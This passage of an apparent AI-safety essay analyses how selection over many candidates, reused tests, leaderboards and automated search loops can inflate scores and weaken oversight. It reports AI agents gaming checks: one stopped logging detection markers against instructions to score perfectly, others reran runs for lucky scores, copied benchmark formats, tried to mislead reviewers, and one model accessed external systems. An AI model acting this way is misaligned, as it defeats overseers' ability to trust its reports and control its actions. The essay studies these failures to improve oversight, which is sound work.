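Their remedy is to choose at random among the drafts in the top 1/M by proxy score, which is the same rule as the quantilizer's. No answer can become more than M times as likely, so the true win rate is at most Mε below the apparent one, however many drafts there are. With M = 8 and a proxy that is wrong about 1% of pairs, the gap is at most 8 percentage points.

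A fixed pass mark works the same way. The first model to pass MacDermott's test is a random draw from all the models that would pass, so its M is 5.6, even after a hundred failures. The failures may show that the laboratory's ideas are poor, but they do not make the test easier to fool. The laboratory loses this protection if it keeps training models after one passes in search of a higher score, or if it raises the mark to match its best model so far. It is then choosing the maximum again, and the limit loosens with every model it trains.

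The guarantee is weaker for disasters than for ordinary quality. A win rate counts a slightly worse answer and a catastrophic one equally, as one lost comparison each. In earlier theoretical work, Huang and colleagues used the average true reward, which depends on how bad each answer is, and found that best-of-n was not optimal. Their proof relies on rare answers whose proxy scores are badly wrong. Sriraman and Block note that such answers hardly affect the win rate, which is why best-of-n does well by their measure. They consider the win rate more natural for ordinary chat, where people only compare answers. But Huang and colleagues' analysis fits the case of an overseer worried about rare, serious faults.

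### Evolutionary search against reinforcement learning

Experiments on whole models offer a more direct, though imperfect, comparison. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights to give short answers, using either evolution strategies or GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. The reward depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer. The shortest correct answer to "Name one primary color" was "Red", so any three characters would have earned the full reward.

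When GRPO training had little or no penalty for drifting from the original model, the trained models sometimes exploited the reward by producing short strings of meaningless symbols. A larger penalty prevented this. Evolution strategies had no such penalty, but the models they trained never produced nonsense in these experiments. Those models earned about as much reward as the GRPO models and stayed closer to the original.

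*Evolution Strategies at Scale* offers two explanations. Reinforcement learning tries variations at every token, so it has many chances to find a single symbol that earns a high reward. Evolution strategies varies the weights and moves towards regions where many slightly different models score well, so a trick that works only for one exact setting of the weights gains little. The paper calls its account a hypothesis that still needs direct evidence.

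Some other research is compatible with it. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reward hacking is linked to sharp minima, which are solutions that stop working if the weights change slightly, and that smoothing can therefore reduce it. In the paper's own experiments, the main direction of the weight updates stayed steady in clean training runs and turned sharply in runs where the model learned to cheat. If these results hold, two methods that reach the same proxy score by different routes may differ in how much they cheat.

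This is modest support for outer selection. The comparison with GRPO covers one simple task with four runs per setting, and the researchers were testing their own method. MacDermott's argument also depends on candidates that the reward hasn't shaped, whereas evolution strategies updates one model up to 1,000 times, so the reward shapes every later candidate. A closer test of his claim would train many models without a cheating detector and keep the first to pass it, then train another set against the same detector. It would compare how often the two sets cheat using a second detector that played no part in training or selection.

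## How much validity do tests lose when developers reuse them?

A test score is good evidence about a model as long as nobody used the test to build the model. This is rarely true, because developers usually see one model's scores before they design the next. This adaptive reuse can make scores misleading even if the questions stay secret and never enter the training data, since developers learn a little about the questions from each score. Reuse can ruin a test quickly in theory, but it has done surprisingly little harm to ordinary benchmarks. Safety tests may be more vulnerable to it.

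### When scores guide the next model

Arora and Zhang's comparison showed that reuse does little damage if developers fix all k models before anyone runs a test of n questions. The largest likely error is then proportional to √(log k / n), so the number of questions needed to keep that error constant grows only with log k. To be 95% sure that every score is within 3 percentage points of its true value, an overseer needs about 2,000 questions for one model, 5,900 for a thousand and 9,700 for a million.

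This assumes that the models are independent of the questions, which is no longer true once developers react to scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) illustrates this with an invented contest in which coin flips decide the correct answers, so no method can predict them better than chance. A contestant submits many sets of random answers, and some score slightly above 50% by luck. Taking a majority vote among those sets on each question adds up their small advantages. By a rough calculation, 400 sets of answers to 4,000 questions would produce a combined entry that scores about 57%, but it would still get only 50% on new questions.

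This is the adaptive case in Arora and Zhang's comparison, where the error can reach about √(k/n), so the test has to grow in proportion to k. If the organiser adds carefully chosen noise to the scores, the test only has to grow in proportion to √k. According to *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026), no method can improve on that rate in the worst case. Going from 100 models to 10,000 doubles log k but multiplies √k by 10.

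Some real tests are reused this much. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) mentions that by 2024 the organisers of the ARC Prize, an abstract reasoning contest, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. Even if all 10,000 entries had been fixed in advance, the log k calculation would allow errors of 25 percentage points on a test this small. For entries designed in response to earlier scores, the worst-case formula does not rule out errors of any size.

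### Years of reuse, little damage

For years, researchers used ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled photographs, as standard tests for image classifiers, and took the scores into account when choosing their models. Benjamin Recht and colleagues later built new test sets for both by closely following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet. However, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, report that differences between the old and new images largely explain the drop. The models also ranked in roughly the same order on the old and new tests, as Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) point out in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. If reuse had caused the drop, newer models should have lost more accuracy, because their designers had more time to adapt to the old test.

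Contests on Kaggle, a machine-learning platform, offer a broader check. Competitors see their scores on one part of the test data during the contest, and a second part, used only once, decides the final ranking. Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared results on the two parts across more than a hundred contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) identifies possible exceptions, the contests with the largest average differences between the two scores, but such differences can also arise because the two parts contain different kinds of data.

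One explanation for the good record is that the models resemble one another. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in pairs. On average, the two models in a pair were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, whereas the figure would have been 62% if their mistakes had been independent. When a second model fails on the same images as the first, the test overstates or understates the accuracy of both by nearly the same amount, so trying the second model gives a developer little chance of getting a higher score by luck.

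This similarity means developers can reuse a test more times. With 50,000 images, the usual calculation guarantees with 95% probability that about 257,000 models of typical accuracy, fixed in advance, would all score within 1 percentage point of their true accuracy. Taking similarity into account raises that number to roughly a million. Mania and colleagues also prove that similarity can help when developers change their models in response to scores, but that result requires a condition on all the models the developers might have built, which is much harder to check.

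### How the Ladder limits what scores reveal

Another explanation is that developers ignore most of what the scores could teach them. Blum and Hardt turned this idea into a rule for running a leaderboard, which they call the Ladder:

1. The organiser hides the answers and chooses a step size, such as 1 percentage point.
2. When a new entry arrives, the organiser measures its error rate on the hidden answers.
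3. If the error is lower than the best so far by more than one step, the organiser publishes it, rounded to the nearest step, and it becomes the new best.
4. Otherwise the organiser publishes the old best again, and the contestant learns only that the entry was not a clear improvement.

In the coin-flip contest, this hides the small differences between lucky and unlucky guesses. It also limits how much anyone can learn in total. Errors cannot fall below zero, so with a step of 1 point there can be only about 100 improvements. Anyone who knows which entries improved, and what the organiser published for them, can reconstruct every reply. The contestant could therefore have ended up with only a limited number of different models, and an ordinary calculation for fixed models covers them all. Bertran and colleagues' count for an AI research agent limits the number of possible models in the same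 way.

The test size needed for a given accuracy again grows only with the logarithm of the number of entries, k. But the guarantee is weak at realistic test sizes. With 10,000 questions and a step of 6 points, the best published score is guaranteed to be within about 16 points of its true value after 1,000 entries, and this margin grows only to about 19 points after a million.

The rule did much better than its guarantee when Blum and Hardt tested it. Their version had no fixed step and published a result if the improvement exceeded one standard error (the typical size of a chance difference). In a simulated coin-flip contest with 4,000 answers, an ordinary leaderboard gave strongly inflated scores, while the Ladder's scores stayed within the range expected from luck. Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 entries from a real Kaggle contest on judging photographs. The rankings hardly changed,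 but that contest had shown little overfitting to begin with.

Few organisers need to enforce the rule if developers follow it by habit. Blum and Hardt argue that people who use a test only to check whether their latest model is well above the previous best are effectively applying the Ladder themselves. This would explain the good record of ordinary benchmarks, but it depends on people ignoring small differences, which an automated search does not do unless somebody programs it to.

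The Ladder also has known weaknesses. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a flaw that leads to severe overfitting when the test is small. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that if one contestant holds several accounts, the test size n needed for a guarantee grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Laboratories that share a benchmark and read one another's results are similar to one contestant with several accounts. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improves the guarantee by adding randomness, so the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−0.4) instead of n^(−1/3).

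### Tuning on the test itself

Fregonara and colleagues measured what happens when developers use the test set to choose a model's settings, which breaks the textbook rule. They used five benchmarks, with eight model designs for each. Two were CIFAR-10 and MNIST-1D, a simplified relative of the MNIST set of handwritten digits. The other three were language tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), whether two sentences mean the same (MRPC) and whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA).

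They did 30 runs for each design. In each run they split the data again, drew 30 random configurations of settings such as the learning rate, and trained a model with each, for a total of 36,000 models across all designs. From each set of 30, they picked the model with the best score on a separate validation set and the model with the best score on the test set. The gap between the two models' test scores measures how much tuning on the test set inflated the result.

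The table gives averages over the eight designs. Run-to-run variation is the standard deviation of the test score when the researchers tuned on validation data.

| Benchmark | Test examples | Inflation (points) | Run-to-run variation (points) | Runs with no inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 48% |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 20% |
| MRPC | 750 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 13% |
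| MNIST-1D | 736 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 41% |
| RTE | 509 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 26% |

In 35 of the 40 combinations of design and benchmark, the inflation was smaller than the run-to-run variation. In many runs it was zero, nearly always because the same configuration scored best on both sets. The top-ranked design never changed, and on three benchmarks all eight designs kept the same order. On MRPC and CoLA, one neighbouring pair swapped places, but the two designs in each pair were too close to tell apart.

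Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers should feel free to admit that they tuned on the test. That seems reasonable for comparing models that were all tuned in the same way. But comparing the inflation with run-to-run variation makes it look less harmful than it is. Run-to-run variation raises some scores and lowers others, so it averages out over many runs, whereas inflation always raises the score. The inflation also tended to be larger on the smaller tests, though the benchmarks differ in other ways too.

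The experiment provides little evidence about adaptive reuse in the strict sense, because the search drew its configurations at random and never used one score to choose the next configuration. The test was used only to select from this pool, which amounts to at most 4.9 bits of selection. Searches that learn from earlier results could produce larger gaps, as Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge. Each of their measurements also covers a single search, whereas a public benchmark accumulates the effects of many teams' choices over years. The results therefore show that a small amount of selection on a test reduces its validity only slightly, as the log k formula also predicts.

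### Many ways to be best

The Ladder works because new records are rare. A benchmark with several criteria can have many more records, since people who weigh the criteria differently will disagree about which model is best. Suppose a laboratory cares about how often an assistant answers dangerous requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. Model A answers 10% of dangerous requests and refuses 90% of harmless ones. Both rates are 40% for model B, and they are 90% and 10% for model C. B beats A if both errors count equally, and C beats both if only refusing harmless requests counts. Each new model sets a record under some weighting, so the leaderboard may have to publish new information each time.

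Allouah and Duchi worked out how large the test must then be. If the number of criteria is fixed, the required size still grows with log k, as it does for models fixed in advance, but it rises exponentially with the number of criteria. Once that number reaches the order of log k, the test has to grow with √k, and the Ladder's special protection is lost. This takes few criteria because logarithms grow slowly. For a million models, the base-2 logarithm is about 20, although the theorem contains an unknown constant and so gives no exact threshold. The problem remains even if the test reveals only which model is best and not its score.

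The result depends on people weighing the criteria freely. If every comparison uses only one criterion, each criterion allows only a limited number of clear improvements, as on the original Ladder. The protection then lasts until the number of criteria is on the order of k, so with thousands of models, it would take thousands of criteria to end it.

Allouah and Duchi also attacked stored results from four language-model benchmarks. Without training a new model, their attack mixes two existing models' answers in many random ways, then uses what the leaderboard publishes to assemble a final mixture that suits the particular questions in the test. They compared single-score leaderboards, which publish only new overall records, with multi-criteria leaderboards, which publish an entry's task-by-task results unless an earlier entry did at least as well on every task and better on at least one.

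The next table gives the results of 250 trials. The score gap is the largest difference during a trial between the best published score and the best score on held-out questions. In one trial in ten, the gap was about as large as the value shown or larger. A false winner is a final mixture that came first on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones.

| Benchmark | Criteria | Score gap, multi-criteria | Score gap, single score | False winners, multi-criteria | False winners, single score |
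|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 6.4 points | 3.9 points | 93% | 56% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 10.5 points | 7.2 points | 88% | 76% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 4.6 points | 2.0 points | 99% | 1% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 11.9 points | 3.5 points | 100% | 61% |

On average, the attack produced a false winner in 95% of trials with multi-criteria results and 49% with a single score. None of the final mixtures came first on the held-out questions. The single-score leaderboard did badly partly because it published every record, however small. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than half a point on HELM Capabilities, the rate of false winners fell to 8% with a single score but only to 67% with multi-criteria results. Much larger margins also hid real improvements.

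These figures describe a deliberate attack with 2,048 entries on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the others. Allouah and Duchi say they don't know how often the same weakness affects ordinary development. Most engineers are trying to build a better model, not to fit a list of questions. The experiment by Bertran and colleagues suggests that this intention matters. The AI agents that badly overfitted their validation data had full access to it and were told to maximise the score by any means. A laboratory that gives an automated search the same aim has less reason to rely on the good record of human researchers.

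### What carries over to safety tests

None of these studies used safety tests, so applying their findings to safety tests requires inference. The most reassuring finding, that models keep their rankings when developers reuse a test, is also the least relevant to safety. A safety decision usually depends on whether a model's failure rate is below some limit, and a ranking can't show this because it stays the same if every model's score rises by the same amount.

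Picking the model with the best test result can make a low failure rate look considerably lower than it is. Suppose 30 models each fail on 1% of requests, and their failures are unrelated. On a test of 500 requests, each model fails about five times on average. There is a 70% chance that at least one of the 30 fails no more than once, so the laboratory could release a model that looks at least five times as safe as it is. The distortion would be smaller if the models tended to fail on the same requests, because their scores would then rise and fall together. Mania and colleagues found such overlap in the frequent mistakes of image classifiers, but it may not extend to rare failures of language models.

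Rare failures also make detailed feedback more dangerous. If a model fails 5 of 1,000 requests, identifying those 5 takes about 43 bits of information, all of which engineers get by reading the transcripts. They can fix those five cases and bring the measured failure rate to zero while barely changing how often the model fails elsewhere. Reading failures helps engineers find the causes, but afterwards the same 1,000 requests are weak evidence that the fix worked. The Ladder would not solve this, because its practical version relies on a statistical approximation that Blum and Hardt say breaks down when errors are close to zero.

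How much validity tests lose also depends on the number of criteria. Developers weigh separate results for dangerous advice, privacy, deception and excessive refusals against one another and against usefulness. This is closer to the free weighting in Allouah and Duchi's theorem than to a single leaderboard score. Fixed limits for each criterion would give developers less freedom to make these trade-offs.

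Reporting only a pass or a fail would help even more. Suppose a laboratory learns nothing about a failed model except that it failed, and stops at the first pass. Every reply before the last is the same, so the replies can't influence which model it tries next. This is equivalent to fixing the sequence of up to k models in advance, so the log k correction applies. On a test of 500 requests, at 95% confidence, the true failure rate of a single model could be up to 5.5 percentage points above the measured rate. For a model that passes within 20 attempts, the margin is 7.7 points. This protection ends as soon as someone opens the transcripts or keeps going after a pass to get a better score. Even with this protection, the margin is far too wide for serious faults, and only a larger test can narrow it.

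A language model may recognise a safety test and behave better during it. ImageNet did not have this problem, because an image classifier treats a test photograph like any other. The theory of reuse concerns the difference between a model's score on reused test questions and its score on new questions of the same kind. If a model recognises that kind of question, the two scores can be close and still misrepresent how it behaves with real users. A new test in the style of the old one, the method that supported ImageNet's validity, would not reveal this.

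## Are outer loops slow, logged and under human control?

The optimistic argument assumes that outer loops are slow, that they leave records, and that a person makes the decisions. Automated search, in which a program generates and scores its own candidates, is a test of all three assumptions.

### A loop that writes its own candidates

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, improves computer programs by having language models rewrite them. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain that a person defines the problem and the system searches for a solution. The person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that gives any version one or more scores. One cycle has five steps:

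1. The system draws a parent program from its database, along with some other earlier programs as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and any background the user has provided.
3. A language model proposes changes to the parent's code.
4. The system applies the changes and runs the evaluation function on the new program.
5. It stores promising programs with their scores, so that later cycles can build on them.

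No person takes part in the cycle. Because the prompts contain earlier scores, adaptive reuse is part of the design.

AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, drew millions of samples from small language models. AlphaEvolve's stronger models and richer prompts let it work with only thousands, so it can spend about 100 hours of computing time testing a single candidate. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in this setting in 56 years. It also sped up the training of the language models it runs on.

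A candidate can itself be a search program, so a log of candidates can understate how much selection took place. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 maths problems, often by evolving programs that search for solutions. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best mathematical object it could, and might try millions. Choosing the best of 1,000 logged programs would count as about 10 bits of selection. If each program tried a million objects, the winning object would be the best of a billion, which is about 30 bits. Neither figure includes what the system learned from earlier scores. Georgiev and colleagues accept that the search programs are hard to interpret, but mathematicians can still study the objects the programs find.

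### An archive of agents

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that selects among whole coding agents, which are programs that let a fixed language model run commands and edit files. The system starts with one agent. In each cycle, it picks an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code to make a new agent.

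In the main experiment, each new agent attempted 10 programming tasks, then 50 more if it could still edit code. The strongest then attempted another 140. The archive kept every agent that still worked, including weak ones, because a later improvement might build on them. The best agent's ancestors included two that scored worse than their parents.

After about two weeks and 80 new agents, the best agent solved 50% of its tasks from SWE-bench, a test based on open-source software projects, up from 20% for the original agent. On a second test, Polyglot, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only to 30.7% on the full test. The gap of about 7 points is roughly one standard error for a test of 50 tasks, so luck could explain it, especially since choosing the highest scorer favours agents that got lucky. Most of the improvement was real, since it also appeared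 on the full test.

Among other features, the agents added their own selection loop, in which an agent makes several attempts at a task and a language model picks the best. Nobody designed this extra selection, and a count of 80 agents does not include it.

### From weeks to minutes

Experiments from 2026 run faster. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) described using Claude Opus 4.8 agents to reduce ten faults in small open models, including deception and flattery. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and tried again. In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model.

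| Loop | Candidates | Time | Average pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench | 80 agents | About 2 weeks | One every 4 hours |
| Chen and colleagues, each fault | About 150 training methods | Up to 48 hours | At least 3 an hour |
| Chen and colleagues, early Claude Opus 4.8 | Over 50 solutions | About 60 hours | Nearly 1 an hour |
| AlphaEvolve with 100-second tests, 20 at a time | Thousands of programs | Depends on the problem | Up to 720 an hour |

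The last figure is an upper limit calculated from the length of the tests, and it doesn't include the time the language model takes to write each program.

Suppose a reviewer needs ten minutes to read one candidate. One person could read all 80 Darwin Gödel Machine agents in about 13 hours, spread over two weeks. The 150 training methods would take 25 hours of reading within two days. At its maximum pace, AlphaEvolve would produce 120 hours of reading for every hour of searching.

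The pace of an outer loop depends largely on how much developers are willing to spend. Georgiev and colleagues found that 20 parallel threads reached a new record much sooner than 2, but made more language-model calls in total. The problem was an easy one, and the cheapest way to beat the published result cost a few dollars in model calls. Developers also want faster loops, so overseers may not be able to rely on slowness. Zhang and colleagues, for example, treat their two-week run as a limitation and hope for more efficient methods.

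A fast loop is less worrying if its candidates can do no harm before somebody reviews the winner. AlphaEvolve's mathematical objects meet this condition. For one family of them, another AI system wrote proofs, and mathematicians checked the hardest proofs by hand after the search finished. A coding agent is different because it runs commands while it is being evaluated. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran their agents in isolated computing environments, called sandboxes, with strict time limits.

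Some newer systems can change more of their own loop. Zhang and colleagues had fixed the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a successor called Hyperagents can also edit its own procedure for modifying itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent and its descendants are as a group, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task. An overseer of an agent like Live-SWE-Agent has no obvious chance to review a new version between its selection and its use.

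### Twenty-seven private variants

Records matter most when someone has a reason to publish only the best result. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that scores models by having users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, report that the operator let some companies test many models privately and publish only the score they preferred. By collecting a sample of comparisons from the site, the researchers identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4, and another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images.

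Choosing the best of 27 variants applies at most 4.8 bits of selection. How much this raises the score is less certain. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect but report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants and about 50 from 20. More variants can't produce a smaller expected maximum, so these figures can't both describe the same simulation.

Their tests on the live leaderboard are easier to interpret. They submitted the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the 17-point gap is luck. If those margins are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical models would score about 22 points too high on average. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Part of this 38-point gap could come from voters preferring one version,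 though the margins of error overlap slightly.

The operator, Arena, replied that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, objected that this does not address the main problem, because companies could still try dozens of models and quietly withdraw those that scored worse. The Decoder reports that Arena also disputed that submitting several variants automatically gives an advantage and said the paper contained factual errors. In its own response, Arena said it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to improve the service for users.

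The reply deals better with luck than with selection. If the published score relies on new votes cast after release, most of the 22 points gained by luck will disappear. But new votes from the same kind of user won't remove an advantage that comes from picking the variant those users like best. The private tests also give companies training data. When Singh and colleagues went from testing one variant to testing three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

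Both sides have a stake in the dispute. The paper discloses that many of its authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and that Cohere submitted private variants for the study. LMArena, the operator, depends on the leaderboard's reputation. By September 2025, its policy was to list only generally available models and to log changes to its method publicly. That log makes LMArena's decisions easier to follow, but it doesn't list every variant a company tried.

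### Recorded, counted and read

The Arena dispute shows that recording trials is not enough for oversight. A trial is recorded if some trace of it survives, counted if somebody includes it when judging how impressive the winner is, and read if somebody looks at what the candidate did. The Arena had recorded the votes on Meta's variants, but the public could count the variants only after Singh and colleagues identified them, and even Singh and colleagues could not read the variants' final scores.

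Some systems may not keep failures at all. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a cycle in which only correct, highly ranked programs return to the database. That helps the search, but an overseer using the database as a log would miss the failures. In contrast, Georgiev and colleagues chose to report all 67 of their problems, including those on which AlphaEvolve fell short of known results and those they tried only briefly.

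A record also doesn't guarantee that anyone will read it in time. When OpenAI's agents attacked the software company Hugging Face in July 2026, they left records of their activity, but OpenAI identified them only a week after the attack ended.

The Darwin Gödel Machine reports a trial that was recorded, counted and read. The system's language model sometimes made up tool use, inventing both the command and the result. Zhang and colleagues searched for agents that did this less. Their program inserted hidden markers whenever an agent really used a tool, then looked for copies of those markers in the model's ordinary text, which would reveal invented tool use. After 150 cycles, one agent had a perfect score of 2.0. It had stopped logging the markers, against its instructions, so the program had nothing to detect, and the model could still invent tool use as before.

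The archive lets readers trace this agent back through two modifications and see which lines of code changed. A similar trick learned during gradient training would be spread across the weights, so nobody could point to the line responsible. This is good evidence that outer selection can be easier to inspect. But the loop still ranked the cheating agent first, above an agent that scored 1.67 by actually reducing the problem. A laboratory that automatically released the top scorer would have released the cheating agent, and could have used the archive to understand the mistake only afterwards.

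Zhang and colleagues had also hidden the detection code from the agents while the agents modified themselves. Agents gamed the score more often when they could see that code. This complicates the idea that a written criterion helps oversight. People need to be able to read the criterion, but a candidate that can read it may learn to beat it.

### Who leads the search

People now hand much of the work in some development loops to AI models. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic produced these figures itself, using ratings made by its own models.

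Outsiders have little to check such figures against. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic argued that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside companies. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, from February, on the risks of AI doing research and development, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR criticised the sample size, level of detail and framing of a survey on how people used the model. The review doesn't show that the later figures are wrong, but it is a reason not to treat a company's own measurements as settled.

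Supervision can also become the slowest step. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has become the main constraint at Anthropic. If a change once took four days to write and one day to review, making the writing ten times faster would raise review from a fifth of the total time to more than two-thirds. A company in a hurry then has a strong reason to shorten the review or give it to another model.

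People still set the search's goal, which can take a lot of skill. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, reports that subject experts worked for many months to discover the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led to valid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed only a few hours to set up a maths problem, but always got better results when the user was an expert in it. In one case, they told the system only that a better construction was possible, and it immediately found much better ones than before.

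They also found that AlphaEvolve exploited weak scoring programs. For example, a program might check a condition only at separate points when it should hold everywhere, so a false solution could pass by violating the condition between them. Whoever writes the scoring program has to anticipate such gaps before seeing the solutions that exploit them.

Chen and colleagues found less benefit from human direction. Thirty runs that started from experienced safety researchers' ideas scored about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. This may be because the agents had access to the same published research in both cases. In this experiment, human judgement mattered mainly in choosing what to measure. People chose the faults and validated the benchmarks, reading about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each one.

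People can still stop a loop, though they may do so after something has gone wrong. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run in August while it tightened its controls, after an unreleased model had accessed external systems during an internal test.

### Guarding an automated researcher's score

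Chen and colleagues built more safeguards into their loop than most of the systems described here have. Before training, each agent had to write a short paper explaining its method. The system froze this text before anyone saw a result, so the agent could not invent a better explanation afterwards. A monitor then read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. A second monitor checked that the code matched the paper. Any later edit to the code cancelled the approval.

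A separate program did the scoring, and the agents never saw the test questions. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and a method scored zero if it failed to improve results on even one of them. A method also had to pass a check for damage to general abilities. The operating system blocked the agents from accessing a held-out benchmark. Chen and colleagues used that benchmark to choose which leading methods to test further, so it was no longer an independent test of the chosen ones. For an independent test, they used Petri, a program that holds simulated conversations with a model to provoke bad behaviour, and did not use its results to select methods.

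The chosen methods did better than the untrained models in nearly all the Petri audits, and their benefits carried over to larger models. This is encouraging evidence that an outer loop can improve more than its own score. Searches that used only one benchmark did not generalise this way, so the variety of tests seems to have mattered.

After each run, another monitor checked the agents' work, including their written reasoning, for signs of cheating. It flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, the agent had rerun the same model hoping to score higher by chance, much as Singh and colleagues had done deliberately on Chatbot Arena. Ten had created training data that copied a benchmark's format, and eight had tried to mislead the reviewer; some cases fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three for its fault, and none became one of the methods the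 researchers reported.

These results depend on the monitors catching most cheating. The same model, Claude Opus 4.8, did the research, approved the code and confirmed the suspected cases, so the checks may have missed tricks that the model didn't recognise as cheating. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to escape detection, and that an agent more intent on reward might manipulate the evaluation or select favourable runs.

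The agents also beat the human researchers' best ideas on all seven faults where the two were compared. But the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 noisy measurements. Chen and colleagues say that this biases the agents' result upwards, and they do not treat the comparison as direct. Readers can also allow for the bias because the paper reports the number of attempts.

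In the experiment on the early version of Claude Opus 4.8, Petri audits guided the search, so Petri was not an independent test. The best solution scored 65% on alignment, close to the released model's 72%. The experiment shows that one AI model can run a selection loop over versions of a more capable one, but it is weaker evidence that the result will hold elsewhere.

### What better records and limits would cost

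A trial register would list every candidate before its result is known. The frozen papers in Chen and colleagues' experiment work much like one. A useful entry for a laboratory would name the parent model, the proposed change and the tests that will decide whether to adopt it, and someone would add the result later, whatever it was.

Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish a permanent score for every submitted variant. This would expose companies' unreleased work, and they might move their trials to a private panel of users. An outside auditor could keep the details confidential, but someone would still have to decide what counts as a trial. Developers can hide selection in reruns and brief pilots if those don't count, but if everything counts, a system like AlphaEvolve could add hundreds of entries an hour to the log, far more than people could read.

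A limit on attempts is simpler. Singh and colleagues suggest that each company should test at most three private variants at once. Cutting the pool from 27 to 3 lowers the maximum selection from 4.8 bits to 1.6, so selection can make a rare trait at most 3 times as likely, instead of 27 times. The winner also tends to be weaker. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 3 is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.0 for the best of 27. Developers could get around the limit by testing 27 variants in nine rounds of three, and could use each round's scores to design the next. A limit on the total would prevent this, but might rule out searches that need thousands of candidates to work.

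Selecting candidates by a pass mark instead of by the highest score reduces the reward for finding extreme candidates. The cheating agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine had a perfect score, so it would have passed any mark. But a laboratory that chose at random among agents scoring above 1.6 would have had a chance of picking the one that did not cheat.

Pass marks have their own weakness, which is that they can miss damage when the test is small. Chen and colleagues document this in their check on general abilities, which rejected a method only if the damage was larger than chance could easily explain. On a test of following instructions, the reported method scored below the untrained model for all ten faults, and for five of them by between 9.5 and 12 points. Every method still passed, because with 200 prompts the check could reliably catch only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Catching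 a 3-point drop would take about 3,200 prompts per candidate. Chen and colleagues kept the test small so that it would run in minutes.

OpenAI proposed a stronger measure in September 2026, requiring safety cases before frontier training runs continue. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from other safety-critical industries. A safety case for continued training would have to cover a system that is still changing, and what that system might do while being tested. For an outer loop, it could include the selection criterion, the number of candidates so far and the results that would stop the search.

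Such a rule would be expensive, because chips could stand idle while people write and review the argument. Reviewers would also need the power to block training. METR's criticism of Anthropic's report shows that outside reviewers can find serious gaps in a company's reasoning, but a review does little if training goes ahead regardless. And if a laboratory can revise a rejected argument as often as it likes, it is running another outer loop, with drafts as the candidates and the reviewer's approval as the selection criterion. The reviewer would then need to know how many earlier drafts had failed and why.

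## Which selection goes uncounted once models are in use?

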